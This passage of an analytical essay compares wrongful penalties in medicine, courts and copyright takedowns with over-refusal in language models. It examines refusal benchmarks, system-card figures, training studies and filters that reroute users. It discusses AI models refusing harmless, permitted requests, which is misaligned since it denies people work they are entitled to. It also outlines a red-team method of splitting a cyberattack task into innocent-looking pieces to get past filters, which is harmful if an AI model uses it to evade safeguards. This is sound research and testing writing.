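| Visits with at least one item refused | 24.2% | 6.7% | 4.1% |
| Average value of a visit | $102 | $135 | $183 |
| Average amount refused at first | $20.03 | $9.18 | $7.88 |
| Average amount never paid | $15.02 | $5.63 | $4.82 |
| Total loss, including the cost of rebilling | 17.6% | 4.7% | 2.4% |

Dunn and colleagues tested whether refused claims deter doctors from accepting Medicaid patients by following physicians who moved between states. Each state runs its own Medicaid programme, so a doctor who moves may have many more or fewer claims refused, while her skills and sympathies stay the same. A rise of about 10 percentage points in the share of revenue lost to billing problems reduced the chance that a doctor accepted Medicaid patients by 0.8 percentage points. The reduction was 1.5 points when they compared clinics of the same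 medical group in different states.

These changes are small relative to the roughly 80 percent of doctors in the main analysis who accepted Medicaid patients. If the effect is proportional, eliminating the 17.6 percent loss would raise acceptance by 1.4 percentage points on the first estimate and 2.6 on the second. Fees matter about as much. A typical difference in fees between states changed acceptance by 0.6 points among doctors who moved and 2.2 points within medical groups.

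A refusal may be correct because the claim is a duplicate, the patient has no cover, or the contract excludes the charge. In other cases, the doctor did the work but missed a deadline or left out a document. Payment on a second attempt doesn't prove that the first refusal was wrong, because the doctor may have corrected a real mistake. Doctors dropped about two-thirds of refused Medicaid claims without resubmitting them, compared with about 40 percent of claims refused by the other insurers. If a dropped claim was valid, the refusal was a wrongful penalty, but it is never recorded as an error.

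The study therefore measures the response to all refusals, right or wrong. It comes closer than the malpractice studies to showing that the abandoned activity was valuable, because these doctors were willing to treat elderly patients on Medicare and many Medicaid patients have few alternatives. But it records only whether a doctor accepts Medicaid patients, not what happens to those she turns away. Some find another doctor, and she probably fills the appointment with someone else. The net loss depends on both, and could be anything from trivial to serious.

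The penalty here is already mild, since a doctor can't lose much more than her fee and the cost of the paperwork. Doctors are put off treating Medicaid patients because Medicaid refuses to pay so often. Dunn and colleagues calculate that Medicaid could cut its fees by 10 percent and its refusal rate by a fifth, keep the same number of doctors and save about $10 a visit. This estimate leaves out any fraud or unnecessary treatment that refusals prevent, so they reason that those benefits must be worth at least $10 a visit to justify the refusals.

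### Judicial errors and crime

The medical studies concern chilling and excessive care. The most direct field evidence on dilution comes from *Judicial Errors, Crime Deterrence and Appeals* (Sarel, 2018), which compares crime rates with the results of criminal appeals in US federal courts from 1997 to 2013.

Sarel treats appeals as an indirect measure of wrongful convictions. An appeal court can affirm a conviction, reverse it, or send the case back to the trial court (a remand). If appeal courts are more accurate than trial courts, a reversal usually rescues an innocent person, which makes obeying the law safer. A remand may leave an innocent person in prison while the case continues, or give a guilty one a second chance. Because American prosecutors generally can't appeal an acquittal, these figures concern wrongful convictions, not missed violations.

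Sarel subtracts the remand rate from the reversal rate and finds that crime is 0.19 percent lower for each additional percentage point of the difference. The direction of this association matches the dilution formula's prediction and the results of the theft game in Milan. The difference between the rates typically varies by about 6 points, which corresponds to a variation of about 1 percent in crime.

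Wrongful convictions are a doubtful explanation for this. The crime rates cover offences such as burglary, theft and assault, most of which go to state courts. In Sarel's 2016 version of the paper, such offences make up only about 9 percent of federal sentences. Burglars would therefore have to respond to appeals in federal courts, where they will probably never be tried. Sarel suggests that people may hear about appeals in the news or through acquaintances and take them as a sign of general policy, but the data can't show whether they do.

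There are also fewer independent comparisons than the 1,424 observations suggest, because the trial courts share 12 appeal courts and Sarel could find appeal results only for each appeal court as a whole. A rise in reversals could mean that appeal courts are correcting more errors or that trial courts are making more of them. Many appeals also concern only the sentence, not guilt.

Sarel's result for affirmed convictions is weaker. In the 2016 version, Sarel reported that they reduce crime, with an effect several times as large as that of reversals. But in the statistical model, the effect varies with the conviction rate, and the large figure applies to a hypothetical court that convicts nobody. The average court in the data convicts 89.5 percent of defendants, and there the effect is close to zero. In the 2018 draft, Sarel claims only that affirmed convictions are associated with less crime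 where conviction rates are below about 70 percent, and very few courts have rates that low.

Sarel (2020), in *Do Wrongfully Convicted Defendants Receive Higher Punishments?*, finds that people whom courts later exonerated had received lighter sentences than other convicted defendants. One explanation is that judges who feel unsure convict anyway but reduce the punishment. The lighter sentences suggest that the standard formula needs a correction. If innocent people typically serve eight years when guilty ones serve ten, a one-point rise in wrongful convictions weakens deterrence only four-fifths as much as a one-point rise in missed violations.

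However, exonerated defendants may not be typical of the wrongly convicted. Estimates of the share of convictions that are wrongful range from 0.016 percent to 15 percent, so nobody knows how many innocent people are in the comparison group.

### Lawful material that platforms remove

Unlike doctors and anglers, online platforms mostly give up other people's activity. Under American copyright law, a platform can avoid damages for what its users post if it promptly removes material after a valid complaint. If it refuses and a court finds wilful infringement, damages can reach $150,000 per work. Suppose a page earns the platform $1 and the platform is 99.99 percent sure that the page is lawful. A one in 10,000 chance of losing $150,000 is an expected loss of $15, so the platform removes the page even if its author values it at $1,000.

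For *Notice and Takedown in Everyday Practice* (2016), Jennifer Urban, Joe Karaganis and Brianna Schofield audited a sample from more than 108 million removal requests, nearly all sent to Google's search engine over six months. In about one request in 25, the targeted material did not match the work the sender claimed to own, which implies about 4.5 million such requests in the whole set. There was some question about the validity of almost 30 percent of the sampled requests.

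The audit measures errors in complaints, not how platforms respond to them. It doesn't show how many of the reported pages Google removed, and a badly written request may still identify a real infringement. In interviews for the same project, some companies said they removed material despite doubts because they feared liability, which supports the mechanism but doesn't measure it.

In 2004 the Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom posted a text by the nineteenth-century writer Multatuli with ten internet providers, then complained to each in the name of an invented copyright society. Seven of the ten removed the text. It had long been out of copyright, so every removal was a mistake. But the group did not vary the threat of liability, so some providers may have removed the text simply because checking it would have taken time. The test is also weak evidence of how much readers lose from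 wrongful removals, since the text was easy to find elsewhere.

More recent figures are larger and harder to interpret. The Future of Free Speech, a research centre at Vanderbilt University, reported in 2024 that between 87.5 and 99.7 percent of the deleted comments it examined on Facebook and YouTube in France, Germany and Sweden were lawful. But platforms also delete spam and abuse that the law permits, and users delete their own comments, so most of these comments might have disappeared even if the platforms had faced no liability.

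### Separating the two fears

To isolate the effect of fearing wrongful penalties, researchers would have to change the rate of wrongful penalties while keeping the penalty for real violations the same. They would also have to track the people who lose out when someone withdraws, such as patients or readers, as well as the person who withdraws.

Refused Medicaid claims would be a practical place to test for over-deterrence. A state could choose medical practices at random and offer them a free second review of every refused claim. An independent clinician would examine the claims, and the state would pay the valid ones. Invalid claims would stay unpaid, so fraud would be no more profitable than before. If the chosen practices then accepted more Medicaid patients, wrongful refusals must have been discouraging them from taking some. Researchers could gauge the value of the lost appointments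 by checking whether people nearby saw a doctor sooner or went to hospital less often.

The second review would also raise the practices' income. Another group could receive the same average amount through a higher fee, without the review. The standard model predicts that both groups would respond equally, apart from the saving in paperwork. If doctors responded more to the review, that would show the special dislike of unjust penalties that the Milan experiment tested for and didn't find.

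A trial would have to be large because the expected effect is small. The estimate from doctors who moved implies that eliminating all Medicaid billing losses would raise acceptance by 1.4 percentage points from about 80 percent. An ordinary trial would need roughly 12,800 doctors in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting that increase. If only half of the loss comes from wrongful refusals, the expected effect falls to 0.7 points and the trial would need about 51,000 doctors in each group. Comparing each doctor's decisions before and after the change would reduce these numbers, but a trial might still need the cooperation of several states.

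## Over-refusal in released AI systems

Over-refusal in language models is much easier to measure than chilling among people, because anyone can ask a model a thousand harmless questions and count the refusals, while it is hard to count the patients a doctor avoided. But over-refusal is harder to explain, because a model can learn to refuse harmless requests even if nobody penalised an acceptable answer during its training.

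### Counting refusals

The usual test for over-refusal uses harmless prompts that sound dangerous. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the example "How to kill a python process", a question about stopping a computer program. XSTest (Röttger and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 such prompts, all handwritten, and OR-Bench (Cui and colleagues) later applied the idea on a larger scale. Both are now mainly of historical interest as measures of the best models. Meta's Llama 2, the best-known over-cautious model of 2023, is also mainly of historical interest. Its smallest chat version refused 22 percent of a set of harmless requests, such as how to get documents out of an office filing cabinet legally, according to *Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026).

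The over-refusal rate depends on what counts as a refusal. Xue and colleagues searched the answers for phrases like "Sorry, I cannot". This method misses evasive answers and can count an answer as a refusal when it apologises and then helps. Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, had a second language model judge each answer, and also counted partial refusals and overcautious replies as failures. The second model's verdicts agreed closely with those of human judges.

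Developers publish their own over-refusal rates in system cards, which report on a model's testing before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, a model released in September, covers 16 sensitive subject areas in seven languages. The table gives the share of harmless requests that each model declined and the share of harmful requests that it gave some help with. Anthropic tested each model once through the programming interface (API) with no instructions, and once with the system prompt (standing instructions) used on its consumer site, claude.ai.

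| Model | Harmless requests refused, API | Harmless requests refused, claude.ai | Harmful requests helped, API | Harmful requests helped, claude.ai |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 0% | 0.34% | 5.33% | 0.47% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.09% | 0.47% | 3.66% | 1.46% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59% | 1.54% | 3.33% | 0.80% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.01% | 0.59% | 3.06% | 0.46% |

These rates are very low, but the harmless prompts in this test were clearly harmless. A model that answers all of them may still refuse many borderline requests, which are the ones a grader is most likely to misjudge. Anthropic writes and revises its own prompts, so its figures can't be compared with another developer's, or even with those in its earlier cards. The company also ran the tests without the filters it adds in production, which block far more than the models refuse.

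The two settings use the same trained model, so the system prompt alone accounts for the difference between them. For Fable 5.1, the prompt prevents about five harmful answers per hundred harmful requests and causes one extra refusal per 300 harmless ones. But harmless requests are much more common. If they outnumber harmful requests on these subjects by more than about 14 to one, the prompt causes more wrongful refusals than it prevents harmful answers. It may still be worth having, since a harmful answer can do much more damage than a refusal.

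### Learning to refuse from correct examples

Three studies from 2026 trained small models to refuse and then looked at what else they refused. In the main experiments, the models learned by copying example answers. Every refusal in the examples was a response to a harmful request, so no acceptable answer was marked wrong, but the models still over-refused.

In March, Xue and colleagues attributed over-refusal to the harmless words in harmful requests. A request for help making a fake testimonial video also contains the phrases "can you help me" and "create a video", and a model that learns to refuse the request may learn to associate those phrases with refusing. To test this, they had GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rewrite harmful training requests so that only the harmless content remained. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one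 legally.

Before safety training, a version of Llama 3 with its safeguards removed refused 4 percent of these rewritten requests. After training on refusals alone, it refused all of them. It still refused 71 percent when the training also included harmless examples and gave them four times the weight. With that same training, it refused 45 percent of looser paraphrases, which shared less with the original request. So refusal rises with similarity to the training examples, as the trigger account predicts.

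The remedy was to train on the rewritten requests too, paired with helpful answers. The table compares 248 of these requests with about 22,000 ordinary instructions from Alpaca, a public training set.

| Llama 3 without safeguards | Before safety training | With Alpaca examples | With rewritten requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics problems refused | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| Hard OR-Bench prompts refused | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
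| Harmful SORRY-Bench requests not refused | 86% | 1% | 8% |

A few well-chosen examples reduced refusals of harmless prompts far more than thousands of ordinary ones did, although the model still refused many more harmless prompts than it had before safety training. But the mathematics result doesn't fit the trigger account very well, because a school mathematics problem has little in common with a request to steal documents. The model trained with Alpaca may have learned a cruder rule, such as refusing anything that didn't look like an Alpaca instruction. A model that refuses 96 percent of school mathematics problems is also very different from any model a company would release.

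In September, Kim and Kim changed the wording of the refusals but kept the harmful requests the same. Most safety examples open with a stock phrase ("I'm sorry, but I can't help with that") and then explain what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim trained four models on 256 harmful requests and 1,024 ordinary instructions, with refusals that used the full response, the stock phrase alone or the explanation alone. In another version, the explanation named the act the user had asked about.

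| Response in the safety examples | XSTest prompts answered, Llama 3.1 | XSTest prompts answered, Mistral | Malicious requests answered, Llama 3.1 | Malicious requests answered, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock phrase and explanation | 39% | 49% | 2% | 0% |
| Stock phrase only | 48% | 56% | 2% | 1% |
| Explanation only | 71% | 75% | 6% | 6% |
| Explanation naming the act | 80% | 83% | 5% | 8% |

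Removing the stock phrase roughly halved false refusals. A Llama model trained on full responses would not explain how to blow up a balloon, while one trained only on explanations did. Kim and Kim describe the two kinds of model as comparably safe, which is a little generous, since the models trained on explanations answered several more malicious requests in every hundred. Llama also answered more of the XSTest prompts when the phrase came at the end of the response (60 percent) than when it came at the start (39 percent).

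Lu and colleagues propose a mechanism to explain both results. When a model learns to refuse prompt x, its chance of refusing another prompt, x′, changes roughly in proportion to K(x′, x), which measures how strongly a training step on x affects the answer to x′. They found that K was high between harmful prompts and harmless ones that resembled them, and stayed high throughout training. In two larger models, safety training raised the refusal rate above 90 percent for harmful prompts and above 20 percent for the harmless look-alikes. Early in its training, a smaller model had about a 10 percent chance of refusing even a request to describe how a hurricane forms.

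On this view, shared words are one reason K is high. The stock phrase adds to the problem because a model writes one word at a time, and its first word largely determines whether it refuses. If every safety example begins with "I'm sorry", they all train the model to start with the same word. That would explain why moving the phrase to the end helped, although neither study tested the two ideas together.

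Lu and colleagues add a stage before safety training that separates the model's internal representations of harmful prompts from those of harmless prompts that resemble them. They report less over-refusal with little loss of safety. The XSTest score is poor evidence for this because the added stage trains on XSTest's 250 prompts, so the evidence has to come from the other test sets.

### How much wrongful penalties can explain

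Under the refusal formula, v > λε, a grader that never flags an acceptable answer (ε = 0) gives a model no reason to refuse to give one. But the formula assumes that the model can tell acceptable answers from unacceptable ones.

Suppose the model can't tell the harmful requests in a group of similar ones from the harmless ones, so it treats them all alike. A share u of the requests is harmful, and the grader makes no errors. If the model answers every request, it gains v each time and loses λ on the harmful ones, for an average of v − λu. Here u replaces the error rate. With v = 1 and λ = 10, refusing the whole group scores better once more than a tenth of it is harmful, even though every penalty is deserved.

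If the grader also wrongly flags a share ε of the acceptable answers, the model incurs the penalty on a share u + (1 − u)ε of its answers. As an invented example, suppose 5 percent of the group is harmful and the grader wrongly flags 2 percent of the rest. The model then incurs the penalty on 6.9 percent of its answers and starts to refuse the group once λ exceeds about 14.5. A perfect grader would raise that limit only to 20. A model that could distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones would keep answering the harmless ones until λ reached 50, even with the imperfect grader.

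Yue and Vance showed that wrongful penalties are enough to cause over-refusal when a faulty judge taught a model to refuse questions about the capitals of former states. The three studies of refusal examples show that over-refusal can also occur without wrongful penalties. Training with wrongful penalties and training on refusal examples both spread refusal from the training prompts to others that the model treats as similar, so counting a model's refusals can't reveal which kind of training caused them.

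Comparing Anthropic's two settings roughly separates the over-refusal caused by the system prompt from the rest. The system prompt isn't part of training, so the refusals it causes reflect a deliberate preference for caution. It accounts for all of Fable 5.1's measured over-refusal on claude.ai, about four-fifths of Opus 5's and three-fifths of Sonnet 5's. Wrongful penalties in training could explain at most the remainder, 0.59 percent of harmless requests for Sonnet 5 and less for the others. The separation is inexact because training also determines how strongly a model reacts to cautious instructions. The comparison also doesn't cover borderline requests.

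Wrongful penalties probably matter most in those cases, and the same system card shows how they could arise. Fable 5.1 sometimes declined to give a drug dose and then described how to make an injection safer. Anthropic's grader marked many such answers as harmful, even when they discouraged drug use, because the company grades conservatively to see more kinds of failure. This does no damage in a test, but if a developer used the same grader to set rewards, the grader would penalise advice that some health workers would give, and the model would learn to say less about drugs.

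The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) discusses over-refusal in its chapter on over-optimization, which means training too hard on a score that only approximates what the developer wants. A grader that wrongly penalizes some responses produces such a score. So does a perfect harm detector if the developer doesn't also reward helpfulness.

### Changing what training rewards

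The simplest remedy is to reward helpful answers to harmless requests that look harmful, which works like Png's subsidy for people who engage in a lawful activity. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards* (Kim and Kumar, June 2026) includes such a reward to stop the model from refusing everything. During training, the harm detector scores only the answers to harmful prompts, while two other models score the answers to harmless prompts for helpfulness. The detector therefore can't wrongly flag an answer to a harmless prompt, provided the developer has sorted the prompts correctly.

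Kim and Kumar also suspect that many models over-refuse because the reasoning they write out before answering often just confirms a decision to refuse. They gave four open models 1,000 harmful prompts and found that the reasoning rarely explored how one might comply. When it did, the answer also tended to be harmful. But these prompts were plainly harmful, and refusing them quickly is not a fault, so the test is weak evidence about harmless prompts.

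Kim and Kumar's method rewards the model for exploring harmful possibilities in its reasoning, up to a cap, and for giving a safe answer at the end. The aim is for the model to work out what a request is for before deciding whether to refuse. At first they combined the two scores and applied the total to the whole output. The reasoning became more and more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and the answers to those prompts became less helpful. Scoring the reasoning and the answer separately solved the problem. They report that the resulting model, SEAR, which has 1.5 billion parameters, balances safety and refusal better than other open models of its class and size, and about as well as an earlier model with 7 billion.

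In 2025, OpenAI introduced safe-completions training, which scores the safety of the model's output instead of first sorting requests into ones to answer and ones to refuse. More serious rule violations incur larger penalties, and safe outputs score higher the more helpful they are.

This applies the graduated penalty from the dye works to a model that can also refuse. If a user asks which cleaning products are dangerous to mix, the penalty for giving a little too much detail is far smaller than the penalty for giving instructions for a poison gas, so the model can risk answering. Small grading mistakes also do less damage, but a grader that took a harmless answer for a serious breach would still impose the full penalty.

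Partial answers also risk leaking harmful information. Fable 5.1's answers about illegal drugs account for most of the gap between it and Opus 5 on harmful requests. Some of those answers may be what a developer should want, but telling them apart from real leaks takes a more precise grader than telling answers from refusals.

### Filters that reroute the user

A filter is a separate model that monitors requests and answers while the main model is in use. Blocking a request doesn't change the main model, but it burdens the user, who may change their behaviour in response. Filters are therefore closer to the fishing wardens than to anything in training.

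The trained model Claude Fable 5 refused 0.01 percent of harmless test requests through the API. Separate filters checked for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model's abilities. Anthropic's launch announcement of 9 June 2026, *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5*, said that these filters were "still stricter than would be ideal" and would sometimes catch harmless requests. When a filter flagged a request, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead, and the user saw a notice.

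This happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions, but the burden fell unevenly. Most requests about biology and chemistry went to the older model, so a biology teacher might trigger the filter every day while a programmer never did. Anthropic acknowledged that some users would find this frustrating.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company deliberately launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, because the model could give real help to someone developing a biological weapon. A more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months.

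A wide margin like this can be right even if nearly everyone it catches is innocent. Suppose, using invented numbers, that rerouting costs a harmless user $1 in lost quality and answering a harmful request does $1 million of damage on average. The developer should then reroute any type of request if more than one in a million is harmful. Similarly, most of the people fined on the lake under the best evidence threshold had done nothing wrong. The $1 figure is the weak assumption, because Anthropic itself calls biology and medicine AI's greatest opportunity to do good, and a drug researcher sent to a weaker model may lose far more.

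In August, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what its biology filter should catch, added detailed exceptions for benign uses and retrained the filter. Biology reroutings fell by about 85 percent in the company's tests. Questions about lab results, symptoms and schoolwork now mostly reach Fable 5, while questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still go to another model, which by then was Opus 5. If the new filter still catches everything harmful that the old one caught, at least 85 percent of the earlier reroutings were of requests that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. Anthropic says the filter still generally reacts to harmful and dual-use requests, but the announcement gives no rate of missed violations. Without that rate, readers can't tell how much of the drop came from a more accurate filter and how much from a more lenient one.

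The term "false positive" is ambiguous here too. The August announcement applies it to low-risk requests that fall within the filter's safety margin. The September system card applies it to uses the filter "is not intended to block", and treats harmless requests blocked out of caution separately. Under the September definition, a developer could eliminate false positives and still turn away many harmless users.

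Rerouting is a much milder penalty than refusal, since most users still get a good answer. But users also pay for some requests that a filter blocks before any answer begins, according to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation*, a help page for Fable 5 and 5.1. The charge applies to the filters for biology, copying and the development of advanced AI models, and is meant to disrupt coordinated attacks on the filters. Blocked cybersecurity requests are free. At Fable 5's launch price of $10 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read), a blocked request of 10,000 tokens would cost about ten cents. A biologist would hardly notice that, but it would add up for someone who probes the filter thousands of times.

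Anthropic says the charge covers the categories with the lowest rates of false positives, which is consistent with the economics of deterrence. Some users will still pay it through no fault of their own, because the filters also read files, search results and stored memories, so a document that someone else wrote can trigger a block. A user can't avoid that by wording requests carefully, much as a law-abiding driver can't prevent the police from misreading a number plate.

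Filters are also more likely to block a security engineer who says plainly what she is testing than an attacker who conceals it. Trajectory Labs, a testing company, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. The filters blocked requests that stated the goal, but the testers got further by splitting a task into pieces that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they ended up with a working attack after a weaker model had supplied the critical parts, though Anthropic expects that weaker models could manage about as much alone. Because attackers can disguise their requests in this way, discriminating power measured on ordinary requests will overstate how well a filter separates them from honest users.

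Fable 5.1's filters block less defensive security work than Fable 5's did, but more than those of the less capable Opus 5. Anthropic kept a wider safety margin than it did for Opus 5 because Fable 5.1 is better at cyberattacks, so a missed violation could do more harm.

These figures exclude people who stopped asking. The help page advises against using Fable 5 or 5.1 for professional biology research, and a researcher who takes that advice never triggers the filter. Wrongful blocks could therefore fall because the filter has improved or because the people it wrongly blocked have left, like the anglers who stayed at home. Anthropic could find out which by checking whether biologists came back after the August change.

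### Vetted access

A vaccine laboratory and someone planning an attack may send the same request to design a viral protein, and a filter can't tell them apart from the request alone. Knowing who is asking may help. Anthropic therefore offers the same model under another name, Claude Mythos, with some of the filters relaxed for vetted users. At the launch in June, Mythos 5 went to existing cybersecurity partners, and the company planned to admit a small number of biology researchers. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, November 2026) says that organisations doing beneficial work in cybersecurity or biomedicine can apply through two verification programmes, which the company had recently expanded.

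In economic terms this is a safe harbour. An organisation proves its good faith once, in advance, and no longer risks a wrongful block with each question. The developer can also keep a strict filter for everyone else while doing less harm, because the people the filter would hurt most can bypass it. The arrangement fails if an attacker gets through the vetting, or if someone at an approved laboratory misuses the access.

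It also helps only those who need it often enough to apply. A laboratory that works on viruses every day will fill in the forms, but a teacher who asks about viruses twice a year won't. Whether the teacher gets an answer from the best model still depends on the filter.
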